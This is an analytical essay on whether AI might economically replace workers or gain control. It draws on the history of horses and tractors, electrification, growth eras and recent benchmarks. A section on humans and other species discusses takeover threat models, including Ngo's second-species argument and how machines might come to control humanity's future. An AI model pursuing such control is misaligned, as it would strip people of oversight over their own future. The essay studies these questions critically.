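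Farms followed the same pattern. According to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, steam engines threshed grain around 1900 and a few also ploughed fields, but animals supplied most of the power for other farm work.

Someone in 1900 could therefore have argued from nearly two centuries of evidence that engines make more work for horses. That had been true of every engine so far, but it was not true of the next one. People rely on the same kind of evidence when they infer from the weavers and bank tellers that machines will always make more work for humans.

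### Why tractors did

The first petrol tractors were also limited. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes huge machines that could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. The Farmall tractor of 1924 could work between the rows and also drive the equipment it towed. In 1932 a manufacturer began fitting rubber tyres, which made tractors better at hauling loads, and within six years 95% of new American tractors had them. By the early 1940s, after many such improvements, most farms no longer needed a horse for any task.

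The table combines the farm censuses with Olmstead and Rhode's figures for tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 13.5% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 23.1% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 46.9% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 2.9 million | 72.3% | 97% |

Horses also needed a lot of care. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri (2013) argue that this became decisive when real farm wages doubled between 1940 and 1950, because working with horses took more labour than working with tractors. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, Csorba (1959) cites a 1943 study in which southern farmers who used tractors for certain operations spent up to 50% less per acre than those who used mules.

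Horses stayed competitive for a time because they became cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode found that the real price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Feed also became cheaper, partly because tractors had freed land that used to grow it. These lower prices delayed the switch to tractors, especially in the South, where cotton farmers could buy horses that northern farmers no longer wanted. The handloom weavers had also kept their work longer by accepting lower pay.

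### Did 90% of the horses vanish in twenty years?

In December 2025 Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote a widely shared essay called *Horses*. He claimed that engines improved steadily for two centuries with little effect on horses, and that the number of horses in the United States then fell by 90% between 1930 and 1950. He took this as a warning that AI could improve steadily for years and then suddenly replace workers.

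The censuses do not support the figure. The number of horses and mules on farms fell 60% between those dates, from 18.9 million to 7.6 million. Horses in towns can't make up the difference, because Olmstead and Rhode estimate there were only 380,000 of them by 1925. The number did fall by about 90%, but over roughly forty years, from a peak of 26.7 million in 1918 to just under 3 million in 1959.

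Sources differ slightly about the peak. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) gives 26.5 million for 1915, in a table that lists only every fifth year. Albrecht gives 27.3 million for 1920, which matches the farm census count plus the 2.1 million horses that then lived off farms. The 90% figure is wrong whichever peak is used.

Jones has a better case for suddenness if we look at breeding. Horses live a long time, so their numbers fall slowly even after nobody wants new ones. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, and found that breeders cut back quickly when the price dropped. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and male donkeys typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade to the mid-1920s. By then, horses made up only 15–30% of the pulling power farmers added each year, though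 they still supplied most of the power in use. Their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

People decided quickly to stop using horses, but the number of horses fell over decades. If AI replaced workers in the same way, hiring would fall first, while most people who already had jobs would keep them.

Slaughter played a fairly small part in the decline at first. According to Csorba's figures, inspected meat plants took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, though by 1956 they took nearly half. Farmers mostly let old animals die and did not replace them, so the number of horses fell with the demand for their work. People are not bred to meet employers' demand, so a fall in demand for workers would lead to unemployment or lower wages instead.

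The horse population has since recovered somewhat. Kilby reports estimates of 5.3 million for 1999 and 9.2 million for 2003, though the surveys used different methods and can't be compared closely. Nearly all of these horses are for recreation, where customers want the horse itself, not just its pulling power.

The tractor displaced people as well. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it was saving the labour of about 1.7 million farm workers a year, or 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Total US employment still grew, from under 40 million to about 66 million. Unlike horses, the displaced workers could learn other jobs.

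### Leontief's warning

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, thought that machines might eventually displace workers as they had displaced horses. In a September 1982 *Scientific American* article, quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, he argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle but computers were taking over mental work, first simple and then more complex. People would therefore stop being the most important input to production. In a newsletter the following April, also quoted by the blog, he compared workers with horses. A farmer could not have put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses less oats, and getting rid of them caused no political trouble, "since horses don't vote".

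Leontief was wrong about the oats. By Olmstead and Rhode's account, cheaper feed and cheaper horses delayed the replacement of horses but didn't prevent it. If the comparison holds, workers who accepted lower wages could delay their own replacement but not prevent it.

He wrote at a time of high unemployment in the United States. The rate was above 10% from September 1982 to June 1983, and he believed that each business cycle was leaving it higher than the last. But it fell to 5.5% or less in several later periods and reached 3.4% in 2023. Employment grew from about 100 million people in 1982 to about 160 million in 2024. The typical full-time worker's real earnings, however, were only about a tenth higher in 2024 than in 1979. Conversable Economist concludes that the effects of technology have appeared in unequal wages rather than lost jobs.

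Four decades of growing employment are strong evidence against a forecast that computers would soon make workers redundant. They are much weaker evidence against Leontief's claim about the long run, because computers in those decades could do only some kinds of mental work.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often reply to the horse argument with the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo published in 1817 to explain trade between countries. According to this theory, two parties can gain from dividing work even if one is better at everything, because the better one has limited time and does best by spending it where its lead is greatest.

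Suppose an AI system can draft 60 letters or inspect six roofs in a day, and a person can draft five letters or inspect three roofs. The AI is better at both tasks, but in the time it takes to inspect one roof it could draft ten letters, while the person could draft fewer than two. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in inspecting roofs.

How much the person can earn depends on the cost of using the AI. Suppose competition pushes the price of each task down to the price of using the AI for it.

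| | AI costs $60 a day | AI costs $10 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a letter | $1.00 | $0.17 |
| Price of a roof inspection | $10.00 | $1.67 |
| Person's daily earnings from letters | $5.00 | $0.83 |
| Person's daily earnings from roofs | $30.00 | $5.00 |

In both columns the person does best by inspecting roofs, and customers have no reason to refuse, so the person has work. But if living costs $20 a day, only the wage in the first column is enough. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the work it favors will pay enough to live on.

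The person isn't necessarily worse off in the second column, because a day's pay buys 30 letters in both. If food, housing and everything else became six times cheaper along with the AI, the person could buy as much as before. The danger is that some of these would not become that much cheaper, since they need land and energy that AI companies also want. Something similar happened to horses, whose hay became cheaper while the labour of looking after them became more expensive.

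A reader of *What About the Horses?*, an essay by the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, argued that a person needs about 100 watts, so if an AI that does better work needs only 10, nobody gains by feeding the person. Another reader compared the twenty years and roughly $300,000 it takes to raise a worker with the twenty minutes it takes to start another copy of an AI. A comment on Tabarrok's earlier post, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, concludes that people would then have a comparative advantage "only in theory", since the resources needed to support them would be better spent on more AI.

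These objections assume that AI will be cheap and plentiful. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* predicts the opposite, because people find new uses for computing power as it gets cheaper, and demand grows faster than supply. That would keep the price of AI high, as in the first column, and leave worthwhile jobs for people. But the theory of comparative advantage can't show whether this prediction about future prices is true.

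### Are people better placed than horses?

In *What About the Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) goes beyond comparative advantage and argues that horses had three weaknesses that people don't share. The first is that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning that one engine could replace roughly the same number of horses at every task, say 100 at ploughing and 100 at pulling a cart. AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and only a little ahead or behind at others, so the two should produce more if each specialises.

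Tractors and horses were imperfect substitutes for decades, but farmers still replaced their horses as engineers fixed one shortcoming of the tractor after another. Early tractors were good at ploughing but useless for weeding, so farmers kept both. In 1940, according to Olmstead and Rhode, 18.6% of farms had tractors and draft animals, and only 4.5% had tractors alone. The uneven abilities of current AI may give workers time, but they protect workers permanently only if AI's weaknesses persist.

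Tabarrok's second point, that horses can't use technology, is stronger. A tractor made farmers more productive because they could drive it, which no horse could do. Better tools have raised human wages for most of the past two centuries, and AI might keep doing so. But this depends on the tools still needing someone to use them, and a tractor that drives itself doesn't make a driver more productive.

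His third point is that people own the machines and decide what to buy. Albrecht develops this into the most detailed case against the horse comparison. When AI makes something cheaper, customers have money left over to spend on other things, and if those things take human work to produce, there is still demand for workers. In 1929 Americans spent most of their money on physical goods, but now they spend about two-thirds of it on services. Service industries pay a larger share of their income to workers than manufacturers do.

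Albrecht counts workers as displaced in the way horses were only if no human labour goes into any stage of producing anything that people buy. This test is too strict, because horses themselves didn't meet it. Farms still had about 3 million horses in 1960, although most people would say that tractors had displaced them.

He also calculates how much work might remain in a bad case. Suppose human labour disappears from 85% of the economy, and the other 15% of spending goes on things such as elder care, surgery and live performance, where at least 30% of the price pays for labour. Workers would then receive at least

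$$0.15 \times 0.30 = 4.5\%$$

of all spending. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but he has only assumed the 15% and the 30%, and either could be lower. American workers now receive roughly 60% of national income. The economy would have to be about 13 times as large before 4.5% of it paid them the same amount in total.

The 15% depends partly on whether people will keep paying for work because a human does it. Albrecht cites an experiment in which people valued an artwork more if others could not have a copy, by 44% for human-made art and 21% for AI-made art. But the economist Philip Trammell argues that AI will keep inventing new products that compete with human ones. Albrecht repeats Trammell's example of original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the American market for fizzy drinks and now has less than a fifth, because customers have so many other drinks to choose from.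 Similarly, most people who like live music also spend money on other things, which could take a growing share of their spending.

Ownership protects income more reliably than it protects jobs. Leontief gave the example of an Iowa farming family that had bought machinery over fifty years. The family worked much shorter hours and might have earned less in wages, but it lived far better because it owned the machines. Conversable Economist points out that the example leaves out the family's neighbours, about 90% of whom had left farming. They found other work, but if there had been none, the family's tractor would not have helped them. Many people own little except their ability to work, so how they would live after economic replacement depends on politics, where they have an advantage over horses because they can vote.

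### Young workers since 2022

The most discussed evidence that current AI is replacing workers comes from Stanford, where Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen study the payroll records of millions of American workers. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. In an August 2026 update, the researchers put employment of these young workers 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

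We would expect a gap among new workers if employers had begun to replace people the way farmers replaced horses, by not taking on new ones. But after 2022 interest rates also rose sharply, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Both changes would hurt young programmers even without AI, although they less easily explain the gap in some other exposed occupations.

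Other studies found little effect. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. In 2025 they reported that chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, ruling out average effects larger than about 1%. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no sign by late 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing unusually fast. Both studies covered broad groups of workers, so they could have missed a change confined to people in their early twenties, and they came before the newest systems.

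Albrecht lists experiments that found large gains at single tasks. Programmers with an AI assistant finished one assignment 55.8% faster, and customer-support staff solved about 15% more problems an hour. Such gains could lead firms to employ fewer people or to sell more at a lower price, and the experiments don't show which. He also notes that the industries that buy the most software pay 67% of their value added to workers, compared with 55% in the industries that buy the least. This shows that computers and well-paid workers have gone together so far, but the software mostly needed people to operate it.

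The case for economic replacement would be much stronger if the gap spread to experienced workers and total employment fell while output kept growing. It would be weaker if the young people shut out of these occupations found equally good jobs elsewhere, as most women who might have become telephone operators did.

### Replacement and intelligence

Machines don't need general ability to replace animals or workers economically. A horse can learn a route, step around a hole and find its own way home. Tractors in 1950 could do none of these things, but they replaced horses because they did more work for less money. The telephone switch and the power loom displaced workers despite having no intelligence at all.

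Machines could also become more intelligent than people without putting most people out of work. In the example of the letters and the roofs, the AI is better than the person at everything, but the person still earns a living when the AI is expensive. If such machines existed and were scarce, employment figures might look much as they do now. Employment, whether high or low, therefore can't prove whether machines have overtaken people in general ability.

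## General-purpose technologies and earlier transitions

Tractors replaced horses mainly at farm work. Steam, electricity and computers spread through most of the economy, so they are closer precedents for AI that can attempt many kinds of job. Their history is evidence about economic replacement, mainly about how quickly it could happen.

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg made "general-purpose technology" a standard term in a 1995 paper. They argued that such a technology leads to further inventions because it makes inventing worthwhile for its users. Electric motors, for example, saved energy but also let engineers design better factories.

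Other economists have called waterwheels, railways, lasers, the internet and even mass production general-purpose technologies. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worry that history may be too short to contain so many separate revolutions. AI has a fairly good claim to the label. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, says AI became general-purpose with large language models, because engineers had built each earlier AI system for one job.

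### Electric motors in old factories

A steam-powered factory of 1880 typically had one large engine, which turned long iron shafts under the ceilings. Leather belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and all the shafts turned whenever the engine did.

Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories were slow to use them. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, reports that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

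Many owners who bought motors used them to turn the old shafts. A common arrangement was "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft that served several machines. This saved some fuel but left the factory much as it was. "Unit drive", which put a separate motor on each machine, was better, but its full benefits came only in a new building. Few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still worked.

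That changed after the First World War, when electricity had become much cheaper and firms were investing heavily in new plants. With unit drive, they could build on a single storey, with lighter walls because there were no overhead shafts to support. They could also place machines in the order of the work and stop one department for changes without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers the extra output from the same workers and equipment more important than the energy saved.

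Economists measure this kind of gain as total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. According to David and Wright, it grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Higher wages are another possible cause of the growth. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50–70% higher than a decade before. This gave employers good reason to use labour more carefully, whatever powered their machines. A statistical comparison of industries attributes 2.4 percentage points of the yearly growth in the 1920s, or a little under half, to unit drive. That estimate has to rely on figures for whole industries because the factory-level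 census records no longer exist, as *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains.

### Steam, electricity and computing compared

To compare technologies, economists divide a country's growth among its sources:

$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} = \frac{\Delta Y}{Y} - s_K\frac{\Delta K}{K} - s_L\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

$Y$ is output, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, $L$ is labour, and each fraction is a yearly growth rate. $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of national income that go to capital and labour. $\Delta A/A$ is the growth of total factor productivity, which is the growth in output left over after accounting for the extra capital and labour.

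By the same method, the contribution of one kind of equipment to growth is its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. The capital of American electric utilities grew 8.8% a year from 1899 to 1929 and earned about 2.4% of national income, so it added 0.024 × 8.8, or 0.21 percentage points, to yearly growth. British steam engines in the late 1700s grew 5% a year but earned only 0.1% of income, so they added 0.005 points. A new technology contributes little at first, however fast it grows, because it is a small part of the economy.

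Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, added up these contributions, together with the gains from making each technology more cheaply.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.008 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.012 |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 alone | 0.98 |
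| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because only the electricity figures include the gains from reorganising factories and only the computing figures adjust prices fully for quality, which adds a little under 0.2 points before 1995. But neither difference is large enough to make early steam important. British factories used low-pressure engines for decades, and for most users water power was cheaper.

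In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated that steam made its largest contribution, 0.38 percentage points a year, between 1850 and 1870. He estimated a lag of about 80 years between James Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity, compared with about 40 years for electricity. In the published article of the same title, Crafts (2004) put steam's peak about a hundred years after Watt's engine.

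Computers raised productivity sooner than earlier technologies had, but many economists expected faster results. In 1987 Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate, joked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Crafts finds it more puzzling that anyone had expected a larger effect by then. Since the lag has shrunk, AI need not take forty years. Electrification required power stations and wires, whereas a firm can use a language model on computers it already owns.

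David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, describes three answers to Solow's joke. Statisticians may have failed to measure the gains, enthusiasts may have oversold the computer, or the gains may have been late. He favoured the last because firms needed new skills, new forms of organisation and new laws, which usually take decades to develop. American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, but it slowed again about ten years later.

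This explanation is hard to test early on when applied to AI. A technology that will transform the economy in thirty years can look the same in its first five as one that never will, so weak productivity figures today are poor evidence either way about whether AI will transform it.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that its economic effects will take decades to spread. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor.

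"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt the products. Invention can be fast while adoption stays slow, because workers have to learn new habits and firms have to reorganise. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which had done well in the company's own tests. When outside researchers checked it on one hospital's patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases.

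Narayanan and Kapoor also question the claim that people are adopting AI at record speed. A 2024 survey found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images. But most used it so lightly that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. If the share keeps rising at that rate, six percentage points a year, half of American firms will be using AI in about 2031, less than nine years after the release of ChatGPT. Electricity didn't supply half of factory power until almost forty years after the first power stations opened.

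However, the two measures differ in a way that makes AI adoption look higher by comparison. The electricity figure is a share of all the power that factories used, while the Census figure counts a firm as a user even if AI does very little of its work. Measured as a share of work done, AI could still be closer to where electricity was in 1899.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported their results in September 2026.

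One simple explanation is that writing code is only part of the work. Suppose it made up 36% of the effort behind each release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before. A release would then take

$$0.64 + \frac{0.36}{2.8} \approx 0.77$$

of the time it used to, so programmers could make 30% more of them. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, but the example shows how much the other tasks matter. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%. People would still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade someone to use it.

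### What slow adoption leaves open

Both sets of figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will spread slowly, but they are not evidence of a limit on what AI can do. By 1900 electric motors could already drive a factory's machines, but buildings, prices and habits delayed their adoption. AI adoption could likewise be slow even if machines exceeded people in general ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor separately predict that AI won't greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, especially if the trained people work in teams and use simple software. They argue that these tasks involve a lot of chance that no amount of intelligence can remove. This may be right for some tasks, but the history of electricity isn't evidence for it. Researchers can test it directly by comparing AI with such teams.

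The analogy's main weakness, which also affects the historical cases Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, is that steam engines, motors and computers did not do the inventing. Engineers spent years working out how to arrange a factory around unit drive, and managers had to learn how to run it. AI that could redesign a business, write its software and train its staff would shorten that part of the delay. It couldn't do much about other causes of delay, such as the time it takes to put up a building or change a law, or an owner's wish to get full use from old equipment. The forty-year lag is therefore better evidence about AI that leaves the redesign to people than about AI that can do it.

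Change may come faster in new firms, just as unit drive spread fastest in new factories. The case for rapid economic replacement would be much stronger if firms built around AI from the start took over whole markets with very few employees. If coding activity kept climbing for years while releases and downloads lagged far behind, that would strengthen the case for slow diffusion.

### Technologies that jumped

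A technology can also improve slowly for a long time and then leap ahead. AI Impacts, the group that dated when machines passed people at chess and Go, looked for such leaps because some people expect one in AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the group had examined 37 trends by April 2020, although its main page counts 38. It found ten events that each clearly produced more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

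AI Impacts measures a jump in technological progress by how many years early it came. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a technology that scored 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year until then, and now scores 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it came 95 years early.

Nuclear weapons are one of the clearest cases of a sudden jump in technology. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. The best explosives rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale over about a thousand years, and then the first atomic bombs reached about 4,500 in 1945. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

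The number of years depends heavily on how the researchers extend the old trend. Going from 0.5 to 2 took two doublings in a thousand years. At that pace, the roughly eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would take some 5,600 years. If explosives instead gained the same fixed amount each year, the jump would equal about three million years of progress. The jump is enormous either way, but other cases are less certain. The *Great Eastern*, the steamship that impressed Butler, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was a straight line or a steady exponential. But British warships had been growing along a steeper, accelerating curve, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

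The choice of trends matters even more, because AI Impacts began with inventions that people thought of as sudden breakthroughs and then looked for data on them. About a third of the trends contained at least one clear jump of a century or more, which AI Impacts treats as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in similar technologies. Even in this sample, only 1.4% of new data points were such jumps.

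Two of the trends come from AI, and neither contains a jump of even ten years. One is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other is the error rate on ImageNet when AlexNet arrived in 2012, but that result is weak evidence because it can be compared with only two earlier years.

Some large jumps mattered less than their size suggests. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of short messages by about 2,000 years' worth of earlier progress. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship could still deliver a long document sooner, and the cable stopped working within about a month. Machines could make a similar leap on one benchmark without coming much closer to general ability.

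The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a more useful example for AI. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly about as fast as an ocean liner, and planes got faster over the following years. But no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles non-stop until 1919, when one crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace points out that planes' speed had improved steadily, but this didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until their range passed a threshold.

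Economic replacement could have a threshold of this kind. If employers could replace a worker only once AI could run a project for a month without help, steady improvement in AI might have little effect on jobs for years and then a large one. Tracking how long AI can work unaided would give some warning of that change, which employment figures alone would not.

The record of jumps is evidence about how much warning people would get before machines exceeded them in general ability, but not about whether machines will do so. Finding few large jumps in a random sample of trends would be better evidence that progress is gradual, and several large jumps on broad tests of AI would be better evidence against this.

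### Hanson's growth eras

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish general-purpose technologies from two much larger changes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Electricity changed daily life, but they don't think it altered the course of civilisation as farming did, or raised wealth and health as sharply as the whole of industrialisation did.

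These two revolutions are among the growth jumps that Hanson used as a reference class in his argument with Yudkowsky. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he modeled estimates of world output over two million years as a few eras, each with its own steady growth rate. He also considered an earlier era, in which animal brains grew. The figure for industry below is the one he used in later writing.

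| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size of the largest) | About 34 million years | |
| Foraging | About 224,000 years | About 150-fold |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold |

Another jump in the growth rate as large as either of the last two would make world output double every three weeks to three months. Hanson found that output grew a few hundredfold during each earlier economic era, and it has grown roughly a hundredfold since the early 1800s. He concluded that this weakly suggests a new era within about a century. He thinks the most likely cause is machines that can do human work, particularly software copies of human brains.

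An economy that doubled every three months could not depend on human workers, because people take years to train and decades to double in number. So if Hanson's forecast came true, it would almost certainly mean economic replacement. But the pattern doesn't show what would cause the next jump. People did the work in all three economic eras, so none of them is a case of machines overtaking humanity.

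This pattern is weak evidence because it includes only two jumps between economic eras, or three if we count the growth of brains, which isn't economic output. The foraging figures come from rough guesses about population, since nobody kept accounts during the Stone Age. With so few jumps, we can't tell whether another one is likely, or whether it would be 60-fold or only twofold.

The data also fit a single accelerating curve, with no separate eras to extrapolate. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that for most of history, population grew faster as it got larger, because more people had more ideas. That curve would have led to infinite growth within a finite time, but population growth began to slow around 1970. World output has lately grown about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, compared with Hanson's 15. A decade of 10% annual growth would make a new era look much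 more plausible, and several more decades at 3% would make it look less so.

### Humans and other species

Humans are the one well-known case in the history of life of a more capable intelligence gaining control over less capable ones. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now survive only as far as people allow. There are a few hundred thousand gorillas and about eight billion people. Humans and their livestock make up roughly 96% of all mammals by weight.

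The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the comparison with gorillas as part of a longer argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He thinks people will build machines far more intelligent than themselves, that these machines will pursue large-scale goals on their own, and that those goals may conflict with human ones. He concludes that such machines would gain control of humanity's future, as a second species more capable than humans. The comparison supports only this last step, not the claims that people will build such machines or that the machines will have goals of their own.

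Humans are only a single case of intelligence leading to control, and other animals don't follow the pattern. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than rats, but rats live on every continent except Antarctica while chimpanzees are endangered. If intelligence generally brought control, we would expect to see some sign of it below the human level. Perhaps intelligence brings control only above some threshold, or perhaps something else gave humans control.

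The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate other species because of cumulative culture, the knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to. No individual is clever enough to invent most of what they rely on. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that is harmful if badly prepared. The Yandruwandha people who lived there ate it safely because they had learned how to prepare it.

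Experiments with apes support him to some extent. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did no better overall at tasks about space, quantity and cause, but they were much better at learning by watching someone else. The children were still developing, so this doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well.

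The timing is stronger evidence. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, yet for most of that time they numbered at most a few million and controlled little. Their power grew enormously after farming began about 12,000 years ago, though their brains changed little. Individual intelligence may have been necessary for culture to accumulate, but it wasn't enough to give humans control.

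This weakens the comparison as an argument about a single brilliant machine. Such a machine would face billions of people with libraries, laboratories and armies, and might do no better than Burke and Wills did in the desert. The objection is weaker against many machines. Language models already learn from a large part of what people have written, and engineers can copy what one system has learned into millions of others, while every child has to learn from scratch. Ngo includes copying and cultural learning among the ways machines could go from matching people to far exceeding them.

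People also have advantages over machines that gorillas never had over humans. People design the machines, choose what they learn and decide which tools to give them. People can also study and use a machine's discoveries, at least as long as they can understand them. For machines to gain control in the way humans did, they would probably have to accumulate knowledge faster than people could absorb it, and people would have to let them act on it.

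Researchers could look for early signs of cumulative culture in AI by leaving a large group of systems to work on a problem for months without human help, then checking whether later systems build on what earlier ones found. Steady gains over many rounds, beyond what people with the same tools achieve, would make the comparison with other species much more relevant to control. If errors piled up and the group stalled without people to correct it, the machines would still lack what, on Henrich's account, put humans in charge.

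## Tests that compare current AI with people

The most direct way to compare AI with people is to give both the same tasks. One test can show only that a machine beats certain people at one thing. Good results by the same system on many different tests are evidence about general ability. Tests built from paid work also provide evidence about economic replacement. None of the tests below measures control.

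### Passing for a person

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants, 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 online workers, completed 1,023 usable rounds.

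Judges picked the real person over GPT-4.5 in only 27% of games, while random guessing would have been right half the time. They mistook ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the person 23% of the time, so they could usually tell a person from a weak program.

GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to play a laid-back 19-year-old who uses slang, writes very short replies and doesn't know much about the world. Without that character, it won 36% of its games. So it won partly by hiding what it knew. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and not knowing something was one of the better clues that a partner was human.

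Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system is, which is not the same as how intelligent it is. They also suggest that longer conversations, expert judges or rewards for correct answers might make the test harder to pass.

### Learning unfamiliar games

A test of learning is better evidence of general ability, since Morris and colleagues count learning new skills as essential to it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little.

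The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is roughly the median number among the people who finished that level on their first attempt. An AI that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The formula caps the credit for beating people, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that matches people on the first four and fails the last gets 67%.

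The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them solved. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline also leaves out anyone who failed a level. A person who finished every level but took one and a half times as many actions as the baseline would score 44%.

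When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves back to the game.

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless the software resends it. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and OpenAI's software condensed the record when it grew too long.

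| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It therefore lost most of its points in the Standard harness because of poor memory, not because it couldn't work out the games. OpenAI had already argued this about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

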